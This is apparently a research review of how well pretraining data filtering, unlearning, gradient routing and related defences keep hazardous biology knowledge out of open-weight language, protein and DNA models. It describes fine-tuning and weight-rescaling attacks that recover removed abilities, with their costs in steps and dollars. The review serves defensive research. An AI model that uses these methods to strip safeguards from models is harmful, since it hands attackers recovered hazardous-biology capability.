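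Filtering defended better than circuit breaking against optimised strings, but worse against prompts that contained a series of solved questions. An attack on the models' activations raised the filtered models' scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions, but not when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the attack taught the models test-taking tricks. A filtered model with circuit breaking resisted both the solved questions and the activation attack better than a model with filtering alone.

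### When the attacker supplies the text

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models can use information supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. Given the abstract, both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well. Models with circuit breaking often failed, even though the abstract contained the answer.

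When an attacker supplies text about the topic, circuit breaking protects better than filtering the training data. It disrupts the way a model processes the topic, so it can stop the model from using the supplied text as well as from recalling what it learned in training. A filtered model can still use the text normally. Combining the two defences therefore helped, but no defence, alone or combined, withstood an attacker who both supplied text and fine-tuned the model.

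O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, which limits how much help the model gives. This limit matters less when the attacker would not understand the paper without help. They also suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could make use of this weakness by training a filtered model and letting only trusted users connect it to a database of the missing material.

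The researchers tried to add protection beyond filtering by training models on false information. They had Claude rewrite the hazardous papers with errors in them, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This gave no convincing extra protection and often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology tests, perhaps because the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject's vocabulary to guess better.

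### Filtering single words

Filtering out whole documents discards useful text when only a few sentences are unwanted, and it misses unwanted sentences in documents that look harmless. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show any dangerous ability, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping the rest of biology.

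To label the tokens, the researchers ran a sparse autoencoder on an existing model and picked out about 600 components that responded to medical text. They marked tokens that strongly activated at least two of these components, then extended the marks to neighbouring words. Labelling all the training data this way would have taken too much computation, so they labelled a sample and used it to train a small classifier. They then tried two ways of using the classifier's labels. Loss masking keeps the medical words in the model's input, but the model is not trained to predict them. Removal also replaces the words with a meaningless placeholder, so they never appear in the input.

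Rathi and Radford trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights and measured the effect as a slowdown,

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_0(\ell)},$$

where $C$ is the computation spent on the filtered model, $\ell$ is its loss on medical text, and $C_0(\ell)$ is the computation an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest model, document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30 and token removal one of more than 7,000. The larger number probably involves some extrapolation. By the rule they used to match training data to model size, the smallest model needed roughly a nine-hundredth of the largest one's computation, so an unfiltered model to match would be smaller than any they trained.

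Other tests confirm that the models had little medical knowledge. The 1.8-billion-weight models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. After token filtering, they answered everyday health questions correctly about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model, and one described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted medical text as well as the unfiltered model did. They compared the filtered models with one that had learned medicine and unlearned it with RMU. At the largest model size, the attacker needed 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and 13 times as many after token removal.

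The figure for document filtering is surprisingly low, because O'Brien and colleagues also filtered whole documents and report a more than tenfold advantage. The two experiments measure recovery differently. RMU damages a model so much that its loss on medical text starts far above a filtered model's, and an attacker has to repair that damage before reaching the target. A multiple-choice test may detect the returning knowledge sooner. The size of filtering's advantage therefore depends on the kind of filter and on what counts as recovery.

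A model trained without data on a subject can still learn to refuse questions about it, but in one study this depended on how the data was removed. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. After token removal, the model refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. After document filtering, it refused both kinds almost equally often. They think a model trained without medical words can easily tell those words from familiar ones.

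This is a modest sign that filtering can support other defences, but there is little evidence that it makes a model harder to attack in general. O'Brien and colleagues examined models from an earlier project that had filtered toxic and harmful text out of the training data. Those models did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones, and prompts containing examples of bad behaviour still worked on them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply.

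### Confining knowledge to removable parts

Filters make mistakes, and a few missed documents may be enough to teach a large model some of the unwanted material. Rathi and Radford found that even a small rise in the share of wrong labels made filtering much less effective. Setting a filter to miss very little makes it discard a lot of harmless text. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when O'Brien and colleagues' classifier catches 98% of the hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous.

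An alternative is to let the model learn the unwanted material in a part of the network that the developer can delete afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced this approach. Normally every training example can change every weight. Gradient routing restricts the changes from labelled unwanted text, as far as possible, to a reserved region:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = (\nabla_{\text{reserved}}\mathcal{L},\ \nabla_{\text{rest}}\mathcal{L}) \;\longrightarrow\; (\nabla_{\text{reserved}}\mathcal{L},\ 0).$$

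Shilov and colleagues later used this form. Cloud and colleagues blocked gradients at certain activations, which lets more information leak into the rest of the network.

The method should handle missed documents better than filtering does, because of an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption. Once the reserved region has learned to predict some virology, it also becomes active on virology that nobody labelled. Its predictions reduce the error on that text, which leaves less for the other weights to learn. When a filter misses a document, the whole model trains on it.

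Cloud and colleagues compared data filtering, gradient routing and RMU on a tiny model trained on children's stories, treating stories that mentioned forests or trees as unwanted. They then attacked the model by retraining it on 64 of those stories. When they had labelled every unwanted story, data filtering held up best, and gradient routing did no better than RMU once they allowed for the general damage it had caused. When some labels were missing, gradient routing beat filtering, though it made the model worse at the other stories.

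Their test on a larger model, with 700 million weights, is less convincing. They routed only 20 words related to virology, such as "genome" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved region raised the loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by even more, 1.94, on general text. After a brief repair and retraining on two hazardous documents, the increases shrank to 0.18 on hazardous biology and 0.03 on general text. Some of the effect was specific to virology, but most of it had gone. The experiment also had no comparison model trained on filtered data.

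Shilov and colleagues did compare their method, selective gradient masking, with filtering the training data. They tried to remove biology from models with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Selective gradient masking also switches off the reserved region while the model trains on text known to be harmless, so that the rest of the network learns to work without it. One filter removed only biology articles, and a stricter one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table shows how much fine-tuning each model needed to predict biology text as well as the unfiltered model did.

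| Method | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Biology filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The strictly filtered model needed about two-thirds that much biology text to catch up, as one would expect of a model that had to learn the subject almost from the beginning. The RMU model needed less than a tenth as much biology text as the dataset contained.

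The model trained with selective gradient masking also needed about 5% more computation to become as good at general text as the unfiltered one. Part of its resistance came from being a slightly worse model. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a less-trained version of the biology-filtered model that was equally good at general text, the two recovered at about the same rate in the later stages.

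The method's advantage was greater when some labels were missing. In a separate experiment, the team trained a small model on English and Spanish stories, with 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, and tried to remove the Spanish. The model learned only as much Spanish from those 144 million unlabelled tokens as an ordinary model would from about one million. But English and Spanish differ in most of their words, so they are much easier to separate than hazardous and harmless biology.

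Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject to every layer of the network. The layer's output is

$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_i m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}}),$$

where $E_1$ is a large core that is always on, the other $E_i$ are the subject modules, and each $m_i$ is 1 or 0. A company could train one model and switch on virology only for approved users. With data filtering, the five versions that Roland and colleagues compared required five training runs. A developer who publishes the weights would have to delete the modules first, because anyone who obtained the complete model could switch them all on.

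Roland and colleagues score a model on a subject by the share of the unfiltered model's training that would give the same loss, so a score of 1 means the model matches the unfiltered one. On children's stories, a model scored 0.78 on topics filtered out of its data and 0.87 after an attacker fine-tuned it on those topics. GRAM scored almost the same, 0.77 and 0.86. MaxEnt, an unlearning method applied after training, scored 0.84 before the attack and 0.98 after it. In a more realistic test, on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, GRAM again matched filtering. When half the labels were missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on the unwanted subjects and filtering scored 0.85.

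Roland and colleagues repeated the realistic test with models from 50 million to 5 billion weights. As the models grew, filtered models and GRAM models fell further behind on the removed subjects and resisted the attack better. The first trend matches Rathi and Radford's results. The second is hard to interpret, because the attack used about half a million tokens per subject at every size, while the training data grew with the model. The attack data equaled about a fifth of the unfiltered data's text on the subject at the smallest size, but only about 0.2% at the largest. They acknowledge that resistance should increase in this setup. The test shows that GRAM resists a small attack about as well as filtering does, but it doesn't measure how much training a full recovery would take.

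### Protein models of five sizes

Developers of biological models, including Evo 2 and ESM3-open, have relied on filtering too. In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute published *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, which tests how long the effect of filtering lasts. The researchers used the ESM-2 design, in which a model learns by predicting hidden amino acids in protein sequences. They trained models with 8 million, 35 million, 150 million, 650 million and 3 billion weights, each on about 315 billion tokens. Their broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences.

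Filtering reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. One test asked the models to rank mutations by their effect on a protein and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion weights, the average correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but by only 0.071 with a filter that removed all viral proteins. For other proteins, it rose by 0.23 in both cases.

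However, retroviruses (the family that includes HIV) accounted for about 77% of the loss in predicting viral sequences in the largest model. They were also the only family with a clear decline on the mutation test. The correlation for the family that includes influenza fell by just 0.018. A developer who looked only at the average for all viruses would overestimate the protection against many of them.

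To test recovery, the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences left out of their training data. At every size, the models again matched their unfiltered counterparts on average, both at predicting viral sequences and at ranking mutations. The table covers the viral proteins that took longest to recover, mainly those of viruses that infect bacteria and of unclassified viruses. The shares, and the costs for the two smaller models, are calculated from the published computation figures. Each entry is a range because the researchers tested the models only at intervals.

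| Weights | Computation (exaFLOPs) | Share of pretraining tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | 0.08–0.12% | about $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | 0.29–0.33% | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | 0.25–0.42% | $47–79 |

An exaFLOP is a billion billion arithmetic operations. The costs are based on a price of $4 an hour for an H100, a chip widely used to train AI models. At that price, pretraining the largest model would cost about $19,000.

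For the proteins that matter most, recovery cost even less than $79. In the model with 650 million weights, performance on proteins from viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens recovered after 1.2 to 1.7 exaFLOPs of compute, which cost about $4 to $6. Performance on influenza A proteins had recovered by the first check, at a cost of no more than about $2.

Training on permitted data also brought back part of the ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins alone, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead, so the gain doesn't mean that the filtered model already had viral knowledge that the training uncovered. Mutations affect viral and other proteins in partly similar ways, so a model can learn something about viral proteins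 from the others. The Wikipedia articles in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment didn't help with virology in this way.

The researchers trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, and stopped at less than a third of the training steps used for the original ESM-2 models. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models was still growing then, so longer training might have made the filter more effective. The researchers also measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins, not how much the models would help someone cause harm.

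### How the cost grows with size

The protein researchers say that one of their results contradicts Rathi and Radford. Both teams measured the computation needed for recovery as a share of the computation used in pretraining. Rathi and Radford found that this share shrank as models got larger, but in the protein models it grew.

Much of this disagreement may come from how the teams set up their experiments. Training computation is roughly six operations per weight per token, so for a model with $N$ weights

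$$\frac{\text{attack}}{\text{pretraining}} = \frac{6N D_{\text{attack}}}{6N D_{\text{pretraining}}} = \frac{D_{\text{attack}}}{D_{\text{pretraining}}},$$

where each $D$ is a number of tokens. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more training data, in proportion to their size, so $D_{\text{pretraining}}$ was about 30 times as large for their biggest model as for their smallest. The protein researchers gave every model the same amount. Suppose that in both cases the biggest model needed ten times as many tokens to recover as the smallest. The share would fall by two-thirds in Rathi and Radford's experiment and rise tenfold in the other.

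Both results can therefore be right, and whether the share falls or rises does not show how much computation an attacker will need. In the protein models, the total computation clearly rose with size, but it is less clear that the largest model needed more data. On predicting viral sequences, the model with 650 million weights recovered after 0.92 to 1.05 billion tokens and the one with 3 billion after 0.79 to 1.31 billion, so the larger model may have needed slightly fewer. It clearly needed more only on the mutation test.

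The researchers had expected larger models to recover from fewer tokens, because larger models learn more from each example. The larger models did learn faster, but filtering had also left them further behind. It is unknown which effect would be stronger in much larger models. Rathi and Radford suggest that a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from a few documents that the filter missed, or from examples in a prompt.

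### Slow to undo, but cheap

A safeguard can last many times longer than unlearning and still be cheap to remove. O'Brien and colleagues' attack used 305 million tokens, about 0.06% of the 550 billion used in pretraining. The protein researchers estimate that such an attack costs about $50, based on roughly ten hours at $5 an hour on an H200, a newer version of the H100.

That is a quarter of the $200 estimated in the forum post about tamper resistance. The estimates may differ because of an ambiguous sentence in which O'Brien and colleagues report that their attacks took about 17 hours on two H200s. If that time covers all four runs, each cost about $50, but if it covers only one, that run cost about $170. A calculation of the compute required supports the lower figure. At six operations per weight per token, the attack needs about 12.6 exaFLOPs, which would take one chip ten hours at the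 efficiency the protein researchers assume.

The smaller models are a starker example of this. Shilov and colleagues' strictly filtered model took seven times as long to recover as the one unlearned with RMU. Under the protein researchers' assumptions about prices and efficiency, attacking the filtered model would cost about a dollar, compared with 14 cents for the RMU model.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps already has the equipment, code and skill to run thousands more, and they do not claim that 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms. But the price of an attack should rise with the cost of training the model. An attacker who needed the same 0.06% for a model that cost $100 million to train would pay $60,000. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that the share might be smaller, and a well-funded group could pay either amount.

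The data may be harder for an attacker to get than the computing power. Li and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on WMDP's datasets and questions, and O'Brien and colleagues estimate that a good set of training documents could cost an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert work. Dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble than the relatively harmless papers they used. The data is much easier to get for protein models, because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases. Nobody has yet measured how good an attacker's documents have to be to retrain a language model.

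## Whether missing information guarantees resistance

The argument for data filtering is that if a model has never seen the unwanted material, its weights contain no information about it. An attacker would therefore have to supply that information, which would take a lot of data and many training steps, so recovery would have to be slow.

O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that a model that never learned the dangerous knowledge would be much harder to misuse. This is a cautious version of the argument that missing information guarantees resistance. If the full argument were sound, a developer could guarantee resistance by showing that the information was missing, without trying every attack.

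### Facts, rules and style

Leaving documents out of the training data does not necessarily leave out all the information in them. Textbooks, news reports and reviews repeat some of what is in research papers, and a filter aimed at the papers may not remove these other sources.

Whether the attacker must supply the missing information depends on what it is. The attacker must supply an arbitrary fact, such as which of four possible results an experiment gave, if neither the weights nor the attacker's existing data contain any clue to it, because training could then produce the answer only by luck.

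A rule is different, because a few examples may be enough to pick it out from those the model could already follow. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses toy models to separate teaching a model something new from eliciting an ability it already has. In one, a learner considers $m$ rules equally likely and then sees an example whose answer only one of them predicts. That example removes $\log_2 m$ bits of uncertainty, so if there are 1,024 rules, it provides the ten bits needed to identify the right one. Such an example has to be surprising, since a yes-or-no answer can provide at most one bit on average, though longer answers can provide far more.

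In another toy model, a task consists of $n$ separate concepts, and the learner has to see each one at least once. If each example covers one concept chosen at random, seeing them all takes about $n \ln n$ examples on average, or roughly 7,500 for 1,000 concepts. Virology probably involves both kinds of learning, since it includes thousands of separate findings but also ways of reasoning that a filtered model can learn from the rest of biology.

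Models also learn the form of a text, which takes few examples and lowers the loss quickly. This may explain a result from Glarou and Jaggi, who trained a model with about a billion weights after filtering out the most medical documents, 20% of the data. After fine-tuning on only 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, the model predicted medical research papers as well as an unfiltered model did. That much text can teach at most a tiny part of medicine, so either the filtered model already had most of what it needed, or its loss on these papers depended mainly on style and vocabulary.

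The paper's main method, DETER, is stronger evidence against the argument. The model trained with it needed 2.09 million tokens to recover, about 20 times as many as the filtered model. Yet the DETER model could contain more information about the removed medical documents, because it also went through upside-down training on some of them, while the filtered model's weights had not been adjusted using any medical documents. Missing information therefore cannot be the only thing that determines the delay.

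The damage the attacker had to repair does not fully explain the extra delay. When Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to the filtered model, the loss on medical questions rose slightly more than it did with DETER, but the attacker needed only 1.5 times as many tokens as with filtering alone.

### The same function at a different speed

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, explain how information and resistance can come apart. Domenic Rosati, who leads the team, also led the work on RepNoise. They measure information as mutual information, which Deeb and Roger also used to define removal:

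$$I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A \mid B),$$

where $H(A)$ is the uncertainty about $A$ in bits, and $H(A \mid B)$ is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows $B$. If $A$ is a fair coin toss and $B$ is a correct report of it, the mutual information is one bit. If $B$ is a separate coin toss, it is zero.

For filtering, $A$ is the set of harmful documents and $B$ is the trained weights. For unlearning, $A$ is the correct answer to a question and $B$ is the set of activations from which the model would produce it. Neither measure describes how the model responds to training. Training changes each weight according to a derivative, the rate at which the loss changes with respect to that weight. Two models can hold the same information and give the same output for every input but have different derivatives.

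A made-up illustration with a single weight shows the effect. Write the weight $w$ as $a \cdot u$, where $a$ is a fixed constant and training changes only $u$. The model still computes the same function. The derivative of the loss with respect to $u$ is $a$ times the derivative with respect to $w$, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes $u$ by $-\eta\,a\,L'(w)$. Since $w = a \cdot u$, the weight itself changes by

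$$\Delta w = -\eta\,a^2 L'(w).$$

With $a = 0.1$, each step moves $w$ a hundredth as far. Suppose $w$ starts at 0, the attacker wants it to be 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and $\eta$ is 0.1. Then $w$ reaches 0.9 after 22 steps with $a = 1$ and after 2,302 steps with $a = 0.1$. The second model looks about a hundred times as resistant, although it holds no less information than the first.

An attacker who notices can multiply $a$ and $u$ together and train $w$ directly, or raise the learning rate a hundredfold. Even an attacker who doesn't notice may avoid most of the delay by using Adam, a common optimiser that adjusts each step to the size of recent gradients. With Adam, the delay would be roughly tenfold.

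Rosati and colleagues ran much the same experiment on a news-topic classifier attached to a small language model. They set one matrix in the classifier to zero, so its output was the same for every article and contained no information about the topic. They then multiplied the matrix's input by a constant $s$ and retrained only that matrix. With $s = 1$, the classifier typically reached 70% accuracy in one step. With $s = 0.02$ it took about 306 steps, and with $s = 0.015$ it had not reached 70% after 500. Dividing the learning rate by $s^2$ cancels the delay exactly.

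This experiment is weaker evidence about filtering than the zero makes it seem, because the team had trained the layers on either side of the matrix on the same news topics and left them in place. The output contained no information about the topic, but the weights still held much of the solution, as they do when unlearning merely suppresses knowledge.

In another experiment, they made BERT-Tiny, a very small language model, unlearn two of four news categories. It took about 252 steps to recover, while a version that had never trained on the news task took about 75. The comparison is imperfect because the second version was much worse at the other two categories. But when they rewrote the weights of one unlearned model without changing its outputs, its recovery time fell from 280 steps to 25.

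Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had already used such rewriting as a defence in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*. Their SpecDef method greatly enlarges some of the factors by which weight matrices stretch their inputs, then adds layers that cancel the effect. The model's outputs barely change, but ordinary fine-tuning breaks the model. An attacker who understands the defence can merge the added layers back into the model, or spread the stretching over still more layers. Adding those layers made a small model four to ten times as large, depending on the strength of the defence. The team concluded that slowing training in this way may prevent accidents but cannot stop a capable attacker.

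A mild version of the same rewriting also worked as an attack. A Llama model treated with RMU had not reached 60% on WMDP-Bio after 510 training steps, but after the rewriting it reached that score in 23. The rewriting also sped up the undefended Llama, from 100 steps to 20, so RMU then added a delay of only three steps.

### The formal result

In the October paper, Rosati and colleagues use "certificate" to mean a rule that turns a measurement of a released model into a minimum number of training steps for the attacker. They ask whether mutual information could be that measurement.

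Let $\tau(\theta)$ be the number of steps an attack needs to bring the loss on harmful data below a chosen threshold, starting from weights $\theta$. Let $B(I)$ be the minimum that the certificate promises for a model with mutual information $I$. Now take a family $G$ of ways to rewrite the weights without changing what the model computes. None of them changes the information, so the same promise has to hold for every version of the model:

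$$B(I) \;\le\; \inf_{g \in G}\, \tau(g\,\theta).$$

The certificate can therefore guarantee at most the number of steps that the fastest-recovering version needs. It could still be useful if every version recovered slowly.

Missing information does not guarantee resistance, because a model with zero information about the correct answer can still learn to give that answer in one training step. In a constructed example, the input $x$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, the correct answer is $x$ itself, and the model outputs $a \cdot x$. The developer releases the model with $a = 0$, so its output is always zero and carries no information about the answer. The loss is $\tfrac12(a-1)^2$, whose derivative at $a = 0$ is $-1$. One gradient descent step with a learning rate of 1 takes $a$ to 1, and the model is then always right.

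Perfect filtering could also produce this model if the developer started with $a = 0$ and trained only the other weights, on harmless data. The weights would then contain no information about the harmful data either. A certificate that covers all models with zero information must cover this one, so it can guarantee at most one step.

The proof counts only training steps, not the work of rewriting the weights beforehand, and the attack is plain gradient descent. The proof also assumes that the harmful documents are statistically independent of the harmless ones, which favors filtering because real harmless documents often discuss the harmful ones. A certificate that also placed conditions on the derivatives could give a stronger guarantee. One counterexample refutes a universal guarantee but does not show how often real models recover this quickly.

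Zero information does not imply fast recovery either. If the output is $a \cdot b \cdot x$, a model with $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ again recovers in one step. With $a = b = 0$, both derivatives are zero and gradient descent never changes either weight. Siddiqui and colleagues proposed the distance that weights move during unlearning as a predictor of resistance. This measure has a similar weakness, because rewriting the weights can change the distance without changing the function.

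Part of the intuitive argument still holds in the one-step example, because the attacker has to show the model that the answer is $x$ and not, for instance, $-x$. But one example is enough, since the model already has the input feature it needs.

In another one-weight model, a harmful example leaves the same information in the weight whether it comes early or late in training, but its position can change the recovery time. The difference is tiny in this model, at most one step by the published formula if the attacker uses the same learning rate as the developer. In experiments on a small language model, recovery tended to be faster when the unwanted material came later in training, but the team did not measure the information in those weights.

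### Making an unfiltered model look resistant

Rosati and colleagues then tested the unfiltered and strongly filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues had released. In their attention layers, vectors called queries and keys determine how much each word draws on earlier ones. Only the product of a query and a key affects this, so multiplying the weights that produce the queries by a constant and dividing those that produce the keys by the same constant leaves the model's outputs unchanged. This change takes one pass through the weights and needs no data.

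They fine-tuned each model on 1,173 WMDP-Bio questions for 293 steps of plain gradient descent and tested it on 100 other questions. The table gives the median number of steps and the average accuracy over three runs.

| Model | Steps to 60% on training questions | Final accuracy, training questions | Final accuracy, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 125 | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 150 | 58.5% | 45.3% |
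| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 125 | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 225 | 61.5% | 42.7% |

The rescaled unfiltered model learned more slowly than the filtered one, although nobody had removed any information from it. The rescaled filtered model learned the training questions about as fast as the ordinary unfiltered one. Early in the paper, Rosati and colleagues write that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues found is simply an artefact of how the weights are written, and that filtering "may have little to no tamper-resistance effect". In the discussion, however, they say only that the result limits what one can certify from information, and that filtering may still be useful.

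The experiment supports the second conclusion but not the first. The theorem implies that measuring what filtering adds requires comparing the fastest-learning version of each model, but Rosati and colleagues did not try to speed up the unfiltered model. In the February experiments, rewriting made an undefended Llama learn five times as fast, so the unfiltered model, if sped up, might again have learned faster than the filtered one.

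On the questions left out of training, rescaling raised the filtered model's accuracy by 8.7 points but left it six points behind the unfiltered model. With only 100 questions, that gap could be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that filtering kept an advantage. The two models' scores were closer on the training questions, but that result is less informative because a model can memorise those answers.

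The slowed unfiltered model is a doubtful example of resistance. Rescaling by a constant $c$ makes one of the two sets of weights learn $c^2$ times faster and the other $c^2$ times slower, whereas in the one-weight illustration it slows all the learning. Steps that are too large can damage a model. The unfiltered model scored above 50% on WMDP-Bio before any attack, and rescaling doesn't change its answers, so its score of 42.7% after the attack suggests that the training made it worse. An attacker would probably have done better by not training this model, or by trying other settings.

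A model can score above 50% on WMDP-Bio using test-taking shortcuts alone, and training on the test's questions could teach it those shortcuts. The filtered model could therefore have risen to 54.0% without learning any virology.

O'Brien and colleagues' main attack used scientific papers instead of test questions and processed more than a hundred times as many examples. Rosati and colleagues did not repeat that attack or the tests with hidden answer options, so they did not show that rescaling lets a filtered model learn virology from papers faster.

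They did show that the number of steps is a poor measure of missing knowledge, and the February paper gives further evidence. At one learning rate, the filtered model had not reached 60% on WMDP-Bio after 510 steps, but at three times that rate it took about 126. At the lower rate, averaging each update over more examples also brought it past 60%, in around 200 steps. Models that had unlearned the material needed only 20 to 66 steps at the higher rate. That comparison still favours filtering, but the unlearned models were versions of a different and more capable model, so it does not isolate the effect of the filter.

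O'Brien and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply. Their paper reports resistance to particular attacks and does not claim that missing information guarantees resistance, so the theorem does not contradict it. But the critique weakens the inference that their models resisted for thousands of steps because the knowledge was absent.

### What the attacker still has to find

Rewriting the weights can change how quickly a model learns from the attacker's data, but it cannot supply facts. Let $Y$ be the answer to a question, $\Theta$ the released weights and $D$ everything the attacker adds. If $\Theta$ and $D$ together reveal nothing about $Y$, then for any way of rewriting and training the model,

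$$I\big(Y;\,\text{attack}(\Theta, D)\big) \;\le\; I(Y;\,\Theta, D) = 0.$$

This follows from the data processing inequality, under which no computation on some data can reveal more about $Y$ than the data already did. After filtering, an attacker may therefore need to obtain the missing documents, or other sources of the same facts, even if they don't need to train for long.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers fine-tuned their largest filtered and unfiltered models on the same mixture of laboratory measurements from viral and other proteins. On held-out viral proteins, the unfiltered model's predictions still correlated better with the measurements, by 0.063, but there was no clear difference on other proteins. When the researchers first retrained the filtered model on the missing viral sequences, the same fine-tuning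 left no measurable gap. The measurements alone had not fully made up for the missing sequences, so an attacker who wanted to close the gap would probably need both.

Deeb and Roger's test, which measures accuracy on independent held-out facts, could distinguish missing knowledge from slow learning if testers ran it on a filtered model, using facts the filter was meant to remove. If the facts were still in the model's weights and the model was only slow to learn, then a better learning rate, rescaling or longer training should bring back some of the held-out facts. If the facts were missing, accuracy on them would stay at chance under all of these changes, however quickly the model learned the facts in the attacker's data. To check the attack itself, testers would also run it on a model that had learned the facts and then unlearned them.

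The 100 questions that Rosati and colleagues held back do not provide this test, because they come from a benchmark in which one question can help answer another.

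## Tests and reports on released models

Researchers who train a filtered and an unfiltered version of the same model can measure the filter's effect, but their models are small and hardly anyone uses them for real work. Scientists, companies and attackers download released models, and sometimes use them in ways no experimenter planned. But the developer of a released model normally trains only one version, so nobody knows how well it would have done with the missing data. A test can then show that an attacker gained an ability, but not how much of the ability lost to filtering was recovered.

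### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2, the model of DNA sequences, comes in versions with 7 billion and 40 billion weights. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained the larger one on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA from bacteria, archaea, eukaryotes and phages (viruses that infect bacteria) (*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*). They left out viruses that infect eukaryotes so that the model would not help anyone design a human pathogen.

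Two checks suggested that the exclusion had worked. Evo 2 predicted the DNA of the excluded viruses poorly, and its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with laboratory measurements of fitness. Its scores for bacterial and human proteins were competitive with those of the best comparable protein models. Neither check involved further training, and the developers warned that further training might get around the safeguard. They also published the weights, the training code and the data, so anyone can train the model further.

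Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, put some of the missing material back. In the first version of their study, they fine-tuned the smaller Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 harmful viruses that infect humans, and a control copy on phage genomes. They then measured perplexity,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big),$$

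where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gives to the correct DNA letter after reading the ones before it. Lower is better. DNA has four letters, so a model that considers them equally likely has a perplexity of 4. The table gives medians.

| Version of Evo 2 | The 110 genomes | 12 other human viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.84 | 3.83 |
| Fine-tuned on phages | 3.73 | 3.73 |
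| Fine-tuned on human viruses | 2.16 | 3.55 |

Before fine-tuning, the model did little better than guessing on these viruses. Fine-tuning greatly improved its results on the genomes used for that training, but this may be largely memorisation. The gain on the 12 other viruses was small, and the difference between the two fine-tuned copies was not statistically significant. Black and colleagues had also shortened the stretch of DNA that the model processes at once, because they lacked the computing power for the full length. They suspect that this damaged the model, which might explain why training on phages also helped slightly.

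A second test measured whether the model could recognise mutations that help SARS-CoV-2 escape human antibodies. The virus was absent from both the original training data and the fine-tuning data. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random escape mutation above a random mutation of another kind, so guessing gives 0.5. The copy fine-tuned on human viruses scored 0.59, while the other two did no better than guessing. If the 110 genomes included other coronaviruses, the model may have learned from those.

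An existing specialised tool scored 0.8 on the same task, so an attacker interested only in escape mutations would have little reason to fine-tune Evo 2. Black and colleagues answer that one general model might help with many tasks they did not test. They measured only prediction, not whether the model could write a working viral genome. They also doubt that perplexity is a good measure of danger, because an attacker can tolerate many failures. A model that is usually wrong but occasionally produces a viable and very unusual design might be more dangerous than a more accurate one that stays close to known viruses.

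GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* calls this result a partial recovery. That may be right, but nobody knows how Evo 2 would have performed without the filter, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out. An unfiltered Evo 2 might also have scored well below 0.8, since specialised tools often beat large general models on tasks involving viruses.

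### Which viruses come back

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well fine-tuning on some viruses carries over to others. They fine-tuned the same version of Evo 2 on most of the species in a genus, a group of closely related species, but held one species back. Within 50 steps, the model predicted the held-back species about as well as it predicted harmless bacterial DNA from its original training data. This took 0.72 hours on an H100, or about $3 at the price the protein researchers assumed.

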